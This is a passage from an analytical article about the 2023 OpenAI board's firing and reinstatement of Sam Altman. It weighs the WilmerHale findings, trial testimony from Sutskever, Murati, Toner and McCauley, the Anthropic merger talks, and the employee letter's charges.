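WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The former directors could cite the first finding and Altman's supporters the second, but the two are compatible, because a board can be entitled to dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without being obliged to. The lawyers also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately set out the board's decision and reasons. This partly vindicates the directors, but it is not a finding that Altman had lied to them.

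OpenAI did not explain what conduct would have required removal, or which of the directors' allegations WilmerHale thought were true. The firm's conclusion that removal was not required therefore does not establish that it found no lies to the board.

OpenAI did not release a written report, although many employees and executives had expected one, according to Farrow and Marantz. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputed this. Outsiders have only a summary, which OpenAI released after reinstating Altman. The new board endorsed him without publishing written evidence, although the staff had faulted the old board for providing none.

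WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety had not led to the firing. This does not contradict the allegations about safety reviews, because a false statement about a review can destroy trust even if the model is harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this point at the trial when Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and misled others about it. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his answer depended on facts that the jury never decided.

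### What the staff could have known

The directors had grounds for distrusting Altman that a reasonable board could act on, but the signatories were right that the directors did not explain those grounds to the staff.

Publishing the memo could have exposed Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, because most or all of its screenshots came from her. That was a reason to keep it private, but it doesn't explain why the board gave no examples at all. The directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT's launch, and they could have told the staff that on Friday afternoon without betraying anyone's confidence.

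Murati testified that she, too, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, although she had supplied much of the material behind their decision. She may have wanted reasons they could give in public, or may not have thought her complaints justified firing Altman.

### A rushed process

Of the letter's charges, incompetence has the most support from later evidence. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond.

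Sutskever had not checked much of what he gave the directors. He wrote, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also suggested people the directors could interview, including Bob McGrew, but did not know whether anyone had followed up. When asked why he had not spoken to several of the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him.

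He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not say that the allegations were false. He also stood by his view of Altman. This is stronger evidence because he had some incentive to be kind to OpenAI, since he still owned part of the company at the time and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

The directors' main defence is that they needed secrecy. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until departures from the board left a majority who were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. An open inquiry would have given Altman time to rally executives, investors and Microsoft. He rallied them within days even without warning, so the directors' fear was reasonable.

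Secrecy does not excuse the board's failure to prepare for what came next, though. WilmerHale found that the board had not expected to destabilise the company. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. He denied this under oath, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". More than nine in ten employees signed the letter. People who had planned the firing for weeks, and thought about it for a year, badly misjudged how the company would react.

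### The charge of bad faith

The signatories also accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith. The later evidence on this charge is thinner, and most of it concerns talks that many signatories may not have known about.

During the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal, and that they then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were far more open to it and that Toner was the most open. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

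Employees hoping for Altman's return that weekend would have been furious to learn of the merger talks. But the company had no permanent chief executive, so the directors had reason to consider every option. Holding two sets of talks would have been bad faith only if they had promised one side that there would be no others, and no evidence of such a promise has emerged. The account of the merger talks rests largely on the memory of one director who opposed them.

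The board's replacement of Murati, which the signatories held against it, also has a fairly simple explanation. She had moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on her later remarks. In messages shown at the trial, Altman, then out of his job, asked her whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." A board that still wanted Altman gone could hardly leave her in charge, although replacing her so soon made the directors look as if they had no plan.

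The directors also had complaints. McCauley testified that they had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Her testimony on this is second-hand, and neither side has shown that the other negotiated dishonestly.

### Whether destroying OpenAI could serve its mission

The most damaging charge in the letter was that the directors had told executives that allowing OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed the substance of this and said that Toner was the speaker. By his account, the executives argued at a meeting with the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. The signatories had left out this context. Sutskever was giving only the gist of Toner's reply, and he thought she had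 put it even more directly.

So she was replying to an argument, and her reply is hard to fault as a statement about charities. Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and exists to pursue its purpose. By that logic, keeping the company alive mattered only as a means to the mission. If directors could never accept the company's collapse, any chief executive with a loyal enough staff could overrule them by threatening to cause it. Zaremba's line that the mission was bigger than any of them rests on a similar principle, though he was writing about two people leaving, not the end of the company.

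The executives had a strong answer. A charity needs researchers, computers and money to build safe AGI, and OpenAI's were all in the company that was about to fall apart. Toner's principle could be correct and still give the wrong result in November 2023. Sutskever himself could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

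The disagreement is therefore about what would have happened next. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the charity would have lost its say over their work. A merger with Anthropic might have kept some of the work under leaders Toner preferred, but that option disappeared almost at once. McCauley's testimony suggests she was thinking further ahead. She thought the stakes for AI safety would get much higher, and a board that could not remove a chief executive it distrusted in 2023 would have had little hope of doing so later.

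Events after Altman's return can support either side. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the kind of safety experience the old ones had. In 2024 the company broke up her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. But OpenAI's lawyer pointed out at the trial that the charity's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked Schizer whether there was any part of the mission the charity could not afford to pursue. Schizer replied that the charity could have had more money if its board had done its job.

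### Why Murati and Sutskever signed

Murati and Sutskever, who provided much of the evidence against Altman, repeated their criticisms under oath in 2026, which suggests that they weren't retracting them when they signed the letter seeking his return. Murati testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

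Sutskever and Murati gave much the same reason for reversing the firing. Sutskever said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone can believe that a chief executive is dishonest and still think that removing him in this way will do more harm than keeping him. The signatories had never vouched for Altman's honesty, so Sutskever and Murati could sign without retracting anything.

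Sutskever also held equity in OpenAI, which was worth about $7 billion by the trial. He testified that he had not worried about losing it that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth at the time. The equity doesn't prove he signed for the money, but his denial is the only evidence that it played no part.

Murati's position is less clear. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, while Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing him "for a long time". Both accounts could be true if Murati listened and complained but never agreed to a firing, or if she changed her mind once she saw the reaction. Toner testified that, in her view, Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising how much her own position would influence the outcome.
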